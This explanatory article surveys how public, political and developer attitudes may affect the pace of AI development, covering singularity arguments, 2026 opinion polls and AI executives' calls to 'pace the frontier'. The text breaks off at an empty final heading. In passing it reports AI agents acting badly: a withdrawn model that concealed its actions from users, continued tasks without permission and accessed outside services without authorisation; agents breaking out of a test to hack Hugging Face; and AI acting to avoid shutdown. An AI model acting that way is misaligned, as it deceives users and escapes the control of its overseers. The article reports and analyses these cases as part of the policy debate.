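# Public and political attitudes toward rapid AI progress and their effect on its development

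## What does it mean to say that attitudes shape AI progress?

Public and political attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are the views that citizens, politicians and the builders of AI hold about how fast the technology should advance and how much control it needs. Some writers argue that these views affect the pace of progress. They think a society that welcomes rapid progress invests heavily in AI and regulates it lightly, while a wary society does the opposite and so slows the technology down. The idea appears in the debate over the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines that improve themselves bring change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Arguments about the singularity mostly concern what machines will be able to do, and attitudes are mentioned in a short qualification that makes sense only alongside the argument it qualifies.

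### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the basic reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that later writers often repeat, he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The paper begins by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though Good favoured this only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

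The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" to the subject, first using it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described a point at which people would have to discard their old models of the world because minds greater than human ones would be driving events. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also held that fear would not prevent it, since any government that banned an advance would hand it to a rival.

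Writers since then have used the terms loosely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them: the singularity is the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds or becomes a better one, is the mechanism.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, works with three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. The argument then takes three steps:

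1. People will at some point build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow in its turn.

If all three steps hold, superintelligence will arrive. Chalmers qualifies every step and the conclusion with the words "absent defeaters". He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two.

He gives two reasons for the first step. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate design ought to manage it faster. For the second step, he argues that engineers can usually improve a program or learning algorithm once it works, so a method that yields human-level AI should yield something better with further effort. Simulating a brain would not be enough for this step, because a more exact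 copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

The third step, Good's explosion, depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, and there is no explosion. Chalmers takes diminishing returns seriously, but he expects even a modest rise in ability to lead to breakthroughs that more than make up for them.

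A more basic objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) illustrates this with the board game go. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skills could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into positions outside their training. Chalmers had anticipated this kind of objection. He suggests replacing "intelligence" with any capacity that helps to build more of itself, such as skill at programming. The argument then depends on a link between that capacity and the abilities people care about, for example in science or war, and he leaves the strength of that link open. The go result is a reason to think the link could hold for some abilities and not others.

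Specialists disagree about the argument as a whole. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers sorted 26 commentaries on his paper. By his count, about four endorsed a singularity as likely, about eleven leaned that way or were at least sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. Thorstad finds that a "nontrivial minority" of contemporary AI researchers support the argument.

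Good's loop has become a practical concern for companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what may follow once AI systems do the research that produces AI systems. The group includes the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A few thousand people now do such research at the frontier, and because AI systems can run in many copies at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. An intelligence explosion, in the summary's sense, would compress years of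 AI progress into months or less. Limits on computing hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could halt or prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper.

### Where attitudes enter

Those obstacles are all technological, but Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" covers a different kind. He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, the argument would reduce to the trivial claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

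Chalmers assumes that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough, and find the circumstances reasonably favourable. If people are able to build AI+ but do not, then either they do not want to enough or the circumstances are unfavourable. He calls a lack of desire to build it, or a desire not to, a motivational defeater. An unfavourable circumstance, such as a world war or an energy shortage, is a situational defeater.

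Motivational defeaters can be passive or active. Most people may lose the desire to build such machines as the prospect comes nearer, or some may try to prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. He adds that nothing internal to AI can rule them out. Prinz (2013), replying to him, concluded that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, which means that forecasting it requires estimating what people will want.

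Chalmers's argument falls short of a theory of how attitudes affect AI, partly because its time scale is very coarse. He allows centuries for the first step, so his conclusion would still hold if a hostile public delayed human-level AI by thirty years. But a thirty-year delay is a large effect for anyone writing a law or planning a career. The claim that attitudes shape progress is at least as much about how soon human-level AI arrives as about whether it ever does.

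Chalmers also writes of what "we" might decide, as though humanity had one will. When a parliament bans a line of research, the ban reflects what legislators want, but it is an external constraint on a company that wants to continue. Chalmers counts prevention by financial means as a motivational obstacle and a shortage of financial resources as a situational one, yet investors who lose faith in a technology can cause such a shortage. A useful account of attitudes has to specify whose they are and how they affect the people building AI.

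### Whose attitudes, and by what route

The relevant people are the public, politicians and developers. Members of the public vote, save, buy products and live near AI data centers. Politicians write laws and spend public money. Developers, meaning the companies and researchers that build AI, choose what to train and release. The groups overlap, and a person's opinion can differ from their employer's policy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the September 2026 paper on automated research, but according to InfoCom, he and the other company researchers signed it in a personal capacity.

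An attitude in any of these groups can affect development in four ways, most directly through investment. Suppose the managers of a pension fund come to expect self-improving machines within a decade. They buy newly issued shares in an AI company, and the company spends the money on chips and staff. If they had dismissed forecasts of such machines as hype, the company would have had less to spend.

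Law is the second route, and even laws written for other purposes can affect AI. Shababi (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect of Technology*, gives the example of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose strict rules on personal data can constrain AI systems that depend on large amounts of it. Voters who care about privacy may therefore influence how companies build AI, even if they never think about superintelligence. Some proposals target AI directly. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, to place independent monitors inside the companies, and to have the power to halt work that falls short of safety standards. These powers would let governments impose what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater.

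Local permission matters because AI models are trained and run in data centres, which are warehouses of computers. If residents object to the noise or electricity use of a proposed data centre and the council refuses the permit, the company has to build elsewhere or later. Here too, the people whose attitudes matter may have no view on the singularity.

The remaining way attitudes can shape AI progress is through developers' own choices. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan because the model fell short of safety standards, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (최, 2026), a report in the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun. The model had reportedly concealed its actions from users, continued tasks without permission and gained unauthorised access to outside services. The report does not mention any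 law as the reason for the decision.

### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

The claim that welcoming attitudes speed AI up and wary ones slow it down can be called the pace claim. In Shababi's version, which is typical, a lack of public trust can lead to restrictive regulation or less investment, either of which delays the singularity, while a stable country with friendly policies attracts investment and brings the singularity closer. The article offers no measurements of trust, investment or pace, and two of its headings still contain drafting instructions with a word count. It is a useful statement of the claim but very weak evidence for it. Shababi also concedes that a single organisation willing to invest heavily could accelerate progress significantly despite regulatory barriers, which counts against the claim.

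The restraint claim is that a receptive environment, meaning a society whose public, politicians and developers mostly welcome fast AI progress, would also fail to restrain AI's dangerous forms. Restraint here means any rule, refusal or pause that stops or slows a particular line of development. The reasoning is that people who want AI quickly will be unwilling to support limits on it or keep to them. Unlike the pace claim, this assumes that people who want fast progress will also tolerate danger. A country could in principle pay generously for AI research and still forbid a system that helps people make pathogens, so the pace claim may be true even if the restraint claim is false.

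Both are claims about causes, and a match between public mood and events is not enough to establish either. The attitude has to change before the institution does. If public opinion turns against AI only after a law has passed, it cannot explain the law. There has to be a traceable link between the attitude and the institution's response, as when a fund sells its shares and gives its reasons, or a legislator changes sides after a hostile election. The evidence also has to rule out other explanations. Investors may put money into AI because it is profitable, regardless of public opinion. An accident may both frighten voters and prompt a law, so the fear need not have caused the law.

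AI progress can also influence attitudes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises the concern that automated research could advance AI's capabilities faster than society can understand and respond to them. Public opinion would then form too late to steer AI's development, however strong it became.

The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates how hard it is to tell whether attitudes caused a decision. Developers' caution may have slowed the product down, but a company with no qualms about the pace of AI might also hold back a model that enters other people's systems without permission, for fear of lawsuits or of losing customers. To attribute the decision to attitudes, we would need evidence that a less cautious company with the same test results would have gone ahead, or that OpenAI itself would have done so before opinion among its staff or the public changed.

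## How fast does the public want AI to develop?

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, and 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). The centre interviewed people online and by telephone from a randomly recruited panel, and reports a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

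Among Democrats, 76 per cent said AI is developing too fast. So did 54 per cent of Republicans, even though their party's president opposes slowing AI down. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) puts the share at 70 per cent among adults under 30 and 60 per cent among those aged 60 and over.

### Has opinion moved, or only the questions?

When asked on 9–11 May how they felt about the pace at which AI was advancing, 71 per cent of 1,549 adult citizens said it was moving too fast (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, the same pollster asked whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly, and 65 per cent said too quickly (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Only the second poll included a "don't know" option, which 12 per cent chose. Leaving them out raises the share who said too quickly to 74 per cent, slightly above the earlier figure.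 The added option probably explains the drop, since nothing suggests that people changed their minds in three weeks.

An earlier poll gives a similar result after the same adjustment. In February, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 16 per cent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Among people with an opinion, 75 per cent said too quickly. A January poll asked registered voters about the use of AI in the United States, and about six in ten said it was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* gives the exact figure as 59 per cent.

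| Fieldwork, 2026 | Poll | What the question was about | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | Use of AI in the US | 59% | about 30% | 6% | not reported |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | AI's advance | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| 9–11 May | The Economist/YouGov | AI's advance | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered |
| 29 May–1 June | The Economist/YouGov | AI's advance | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
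| 24–28 September | Labow, for AP-NORC | AI's development in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

On the two questions that mention the United States, 6 and 8 per cent of respondents answered "too slow", compared with 1 or 2 per cent on the other three. Mentioning the country may lead a few more respondents to think of foreign rivals, though the polls also differ in whom they reached and how. The table does not show a trend. It also cannot show whether alarm rose after July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because no pollster in it asked an identical question before and after.

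A majority already wanted slower development in 2023. That July, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 per cent to speed it up. The question concerned what should happen, not how voters judged the current pace, so the drop from 72 per cent in 2023 to 64 per cent in 2026 does not show that concern fell.

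We can measure change over time only on questions that pollsters have repeated, and these concern harm and jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a random-dial telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, with comparisons to April 2025. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent, and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent. Both changes are too large to be explained by sampling error. Part of the increase in expected harm reflects people forming an opinion, since the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38 to 34 per cent. In the same poll, 51 per cent said AI was moving faster than they had expected, but this doesn't show whether they welcomed that pace or worried about it.

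The recent souring on AI looks less dramatic in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, because its data go back to 2023. The share saying AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026, so a comparison that starts in 2025, as Quinnipiac's does, starts from a low point. Among adults under 30, however, the share fell from 30 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2024, then rose to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026.

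That shift might explain why the young were the more worried group in the September poll. In May they were less worried than older people, with 64 per cent of under-30s and 79 per cent of people aged 65 and over saying AI was developing too fast (YouGov, 2026). The January poll of voters showed the same pattern. Young adults may have turned against the pace over the summer, or the September panel may have reached a different sort of young person. Quinnipiac's phone poll in March found almost no difference by age, with 78 per cent of the youngest generation and 82 per cent of baby boomers at least somewhat concerned about AI. The age groups are too small and the results too inconsistent to support an argument based on the gap between young and old.

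After the November midterm elections, NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cited a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent said technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society and 84 per cent saw AI as a threat to American workers. These answers concern harm and jobs rather than the pace of AI development. They are consistent with the earlier answers but do not show a shift in either direction.

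### What people may mean by "too fast"

Pointer's article states that 70 per cent of under-30s think the technology "should be slowed", but the question was whether AI is developing too fast. People can think it is without wanting it slowed, for example because they may want the law to move faster. The January poll gives some support to this reading, since 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

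Jobs are the most widespread worry. In Gallup's survey 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, and in a May poll by CBS News (2026) 65 per cent expected a decrease. People are less worried about their own work. Quinnipiac found 30 per cent of employed adults concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. In YouGov's May poll, 74 per cent of those very worried about jobs their families depended on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35 per cent of those not worried at all. A government that wanted to address these fears could pay for retraining or limit how employers use AI. Stopping the training of new models would help these workers less, because employers could still replace people with existing models.

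Loss of control calls for different measures, such as safety tests before release or the power to halt the most capable systems. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. The share who fear a catastrophe is harder to establish because it depends heavily on the question's wording. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, about three in four voters thought AI *could eventually* threaten the existence of the human race. A YouGov poll of March 2025 found 37 per cent *concerned* that AI could end it. In June 2026, 22 per cent agreed that everyone on earth *will* die if anybody builds a superintelligence, while 50 per cent disagreed. YouGov (2026) adapted that statement from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky but did not tell respondents its source. A person could consistently give the worried answer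 to the first two questions and reject the third.

Others mainly distrust the companies. Only 27 per cent of adults in Gallup's survey trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, and 76 per cent in Quinnipiac's thought businesses were not open enough about how they use it. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), a majority thought companies were investing too much in AI. People who distrust the companies might ask for outside audits, disclosure or legal liability, and a slower pace under the same management might not satisfy them.

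People often hold several of these worries at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was jobs, picturing self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night, but he also brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who uses AI to prepare lessons, objected that the government lets companies do as they please. Respondents to the AP-NORC poll rated each priority separately and could call all of them very important, so they did not have to choose among these concerns. About as many wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under control. Roughly half called promoting innovation very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with countries such as China.

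### What people choose when they have alternatives

The AI Policy Institute tried to get past this difficulty in June 2026 by making people choose. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which most policy questions set two approaches side by side. The respondent had to pick one or answer "not sure". Three approaches to the most advanced AI met each other in pairs:

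- Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build in safety and security measures, including guardrails to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- Under no regulation, users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity.
- Under a temporary ban, nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and standards to the ban by 66 to 21. When the institute asked them to choose between the ban and no regulation, they chose the ban by 63 to 17. The electorate as a whole therefore ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last.

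We learn more from this design than we could from a question about pace. Support for the ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was standards, so a pollster who offered only the two extremes could report that the public wants AI development stopped. Most of these voters seem to want development to continue under conditions, and they want the government to enforce those conditions. Sixty-five per cent preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, and 62 per cent preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. Only 16 per cent favoured preemption, a national rule that would override state AI laws.

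The pairs were somewhat uneven, though. The institute says it matched each option with its strongest objection, but the standards option came with protection against bioweapons, while the no-regulation option came with a rule about who answers for crimes. An advocate of light regulation would have preferred to mention new medicines or cheaper services. Standards were also the moderate choice among the three, and moderate choices attract people who have not thought much about a subject. These features probably inflated the 70-point lead over no regulation, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

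The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked a similar question about more extreme technology. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, including improving themselves. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. That figure includes the 30 per cent who chose never. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

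At least three in ten adults object to developing superhuman AI under present conditions but expect it to happen anyway. In the full results of Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 67 per cent thought it would be developed and 23 per cent thought technical limits or government would prevent it. The 67 per cent must overlap with the 64 per cent who object, because the two figures add up to more than 100. Theusch said much the same of AI in general, that he could do nothing to control it.

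Wary attitudes may not slow AI down if people also think its development is inevitable, because they then have less reason to campaign or vote against it. But someone who expects superhuman AI within five years, as about half the respondents did, has a reason to press for safeguards now. The survey did not cover what people were prepared to do about their views, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

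### How far the answers can be trusted

Two of the surveys most favourable to regulation come from organisations that want it. Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to put in a heading. The AI Policy Institute, for example, claims in a heading of its report that every oversight measure tested has more than 65 per cent support among Republicans, but a different chart in the same report puts Republican support for government-led safety standards at 61 per cent. The institute did publish its complete question wording, which makes such checks possible.

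Pollsters without a stake in AI policy have found majorities on the same side. For a Fox News poll in May, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80 per cent put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, while 19 per cent put innovation first. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, as did 65 per cent in a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The majority therefore does not depend on sponsors' influence, though that influence may have raised some of the figures.

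Opt-in sampling is a separate problem. The AI Policy Institute bought its respondents from web panels that people choose to join, and YouGov (2026) also describes its panel as opt-in. Pollsters correct such samples by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. The institute weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but this cannot correct for differences within those groups. If the 60-year-olds who join web panels are more at ease with technology than other 60-year-olds of the same education and politics, the results will be biased, and the published margin of error does not include that bias. The random samples used by AP-NORC and Quinnipiac are less prone to this bias. They also show a wary majority, so the opt-in polls are unlikely to be wrong about the direction of public opinion.

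Question wording distorts poll results more, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, particularly on subjects they have no firm view of. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But only 21 per cent chose a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe when the alternative was standards. The proposals differ, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Still, both make further development wait for proof of safety, so the 82 per cent figure alone could overstate support for a halt.

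The Future of Life Institute's survey asked people to support or oppose several approaches separately, and its results show the same tendency to agree with whatever is proposed. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. Even more of that group supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some of them must have endorsed both. This tendency may also have inflated the survey's best-known result, that 73 per cent of adults want heavy regulation.

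Public worry about AI is harder to dismiss as ignorance than it first appears. Just over half of Quinnipiac's respondents said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, but 50 per cent of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Bryson Gillette tested knowledge with a quiz on what AI can already do, and 72 per cent of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. However, a high score partly reflects having heard about the dangers, because two of the correct answers were that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down.

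Because the public knows little about AI, its opinions are easy to change. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. Some of that range reflects real differences between the policies described, but a politician would still reasonably conclude that a majority supports oversight and that its size depends on how supporters and opponents describe the choice.

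### Direction and salience

A legislator needs to know which side voters take on an issue and also how much it affects their vote, which political scientists call salience. An opinion that 64 per cent of people hold weakly may matter less to a legislator than one that 10 per cent will change their vote over.

Polls can find large majorities concerned about AI without showing how much the issue matters to voters relative to others. Pollsters usually measure that by asking people to name the most important issue facing the country, or the one that will decide their vote, so that respondents weigh AI against prices, health care and war. In the May Fox News poll, 77 per cent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but the question was about AI alone, and people can call many things urgent if they do not have to rank them. In the AI Policy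 Institute's survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is a forecast about politics in general and little evidence of whether AI will affect respondents' own votes. The questions about pace do not compare AI with other issues either, so a large majority on any of these questions is compatible with AI ranking near the bottom of voters' concerns.

Most people think AI affects their own lives, but only about one in five feel or expect a large effect. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 80 per cent thought AI already affected their day-to-day lives, though only 21 per cent said it did so a lot. In the Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 19 per cent expected AI to have a great deal of impact on their own lives, 33 per cent expected some and 38 per cent little or none. These answers are only an indirect guide to how much AI matters to voters.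 They don't show how it would rank against the price of food, and people may also vote on what they fear for society.

In AP-NORC's September poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Yet only 23 per cent trusted the Democratic Party more than the Republicans to handle it, while 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. A voter who put AI first would therefore often have had no party to reward for slowing it down.

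## What do AI developers think of the pace, and does it change what they do?

The people who build AI are more hopeful about it than the public, but they disagree about how fast it should advance. Their opinions can take effect quickly, because a chief executive can postpone a model without waiting for a law or an election. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, called for slower progress. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also held back some of their own work. But both had recently found that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had entered other organisations' computers without permission, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from a change of mind and how much from the incidents.

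### What researchers told pollsters

The largest survey of AI researchers found no majority for either a slower or a faster pace. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, wrote to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, about 15 per cent of those invited. Asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose a slower rate than the present one, 27 per cent the present rate and 38 per cent a faster one. The median respondent also put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent, as in the project's 2022 survey, which had 738 replies and a response rate of 17 per cent. Most of the people invited did not reply, and strong feelings about AI's future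 may have influenced who did.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Only 39 per cent of experts expected it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64 per cent of the public. Similar shares of both groups, 56 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of the public, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. There is no complete list of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, so the expert figures describe only the people who answered.

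Specialists in AI governance and safety have gone further and endorsed pauses in principle. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how companies could halt work together, cites a 2023 survey of 51 experts. Of these, 93 per cent thought laboratories working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This near-unanimity depends on the word "sufficiently", since people who agree with the statement could still disagree about whether any given model is dangerous enough to justify a pause.

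In these surveys, AI researchers expected more good from AI than the public did and wanted about as much regulation. All the surveys predate the events of 2026, so they cannot show whether researchers have since changed their minds about the pace.

### From acceleration to pacing

The investor Marc Andreessen made an early, blunt case for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He treats technology as the main source of human welfare and expects AI to save lives, for instance through medicine. He argues that slowing AI down would therefore cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder. He had already attacked the motives of those who disagree. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote him dividing them into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", the latter being chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out new competitors.

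Andreessen emphasizes the people whom earlier AI would save. He gives little consideration to the possibility that haste produces an AI system that does great harm, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to weigh it against the lives saved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that earlier AI would save lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still concludes that companies must improve their models more slowly.

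He says he came to this position only in the preceding months, and he gives two reasons. The first is that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that a more capable group with a similar disregard for instructions could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

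Amodei saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He argues that slowing down is useful only if researchers can use the extra time, and that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about how dangerous systems behave. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he thinks even one or two extra years spent on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. An accelerationist rebutting him would have to show that the extra time would not help the research, or that the benefits lost by waiting outweigh the reduction in risk.

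Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei does not want training to stop, a point he returned to at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

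Many of his industry colleagues had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of the leading AI companies that appeared on 28 July. The signatories warned that automated research could push AI's abilities beyond human understanding and control, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for a slowdown, according to the text that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

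*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories from the first day, lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. Besides Amodei, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

We can infer fairly little from a signature about the pace the signatory wanted. The signatories disagreed with one another, as The Decoder reported, and the letter asked only for the ability to brake. OpenAI endorsed it as a company but said the world would need to pace progress "at some point in the future", in a statement that thezvi also quotes. Someone who wanted full speed in 2026 and a brake for 2028 could consistently have signed. Because the signatories were self-selected, the letter cannot show what most employees thought.

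Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, responded to Amodei's September essay by agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

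Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release is a much weaker restraint than slowing research, because it protects the public from misuse of that model but still lets the company use it internally to design the next one. If the main danger is that AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow, withholding products would not reduce it.

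Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position shows that a company can delay a product without its leader wanting slower progress in general.

By the end of November, Altman was asking for limits while still arguing for further progress. He said he loved technological acceleration but loved people more, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but propose a cap on how far it may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show they can reliably monitor a model before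 crossing the first threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

On policy, Amodei and Altman are closer than Andreessen to the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey, who mostly preferred compulsory standards. Their larger difference with the public is over trust. Both expect great benefits from AI that their own companies build, while most adults in Gallup's survey did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

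### What the companies did

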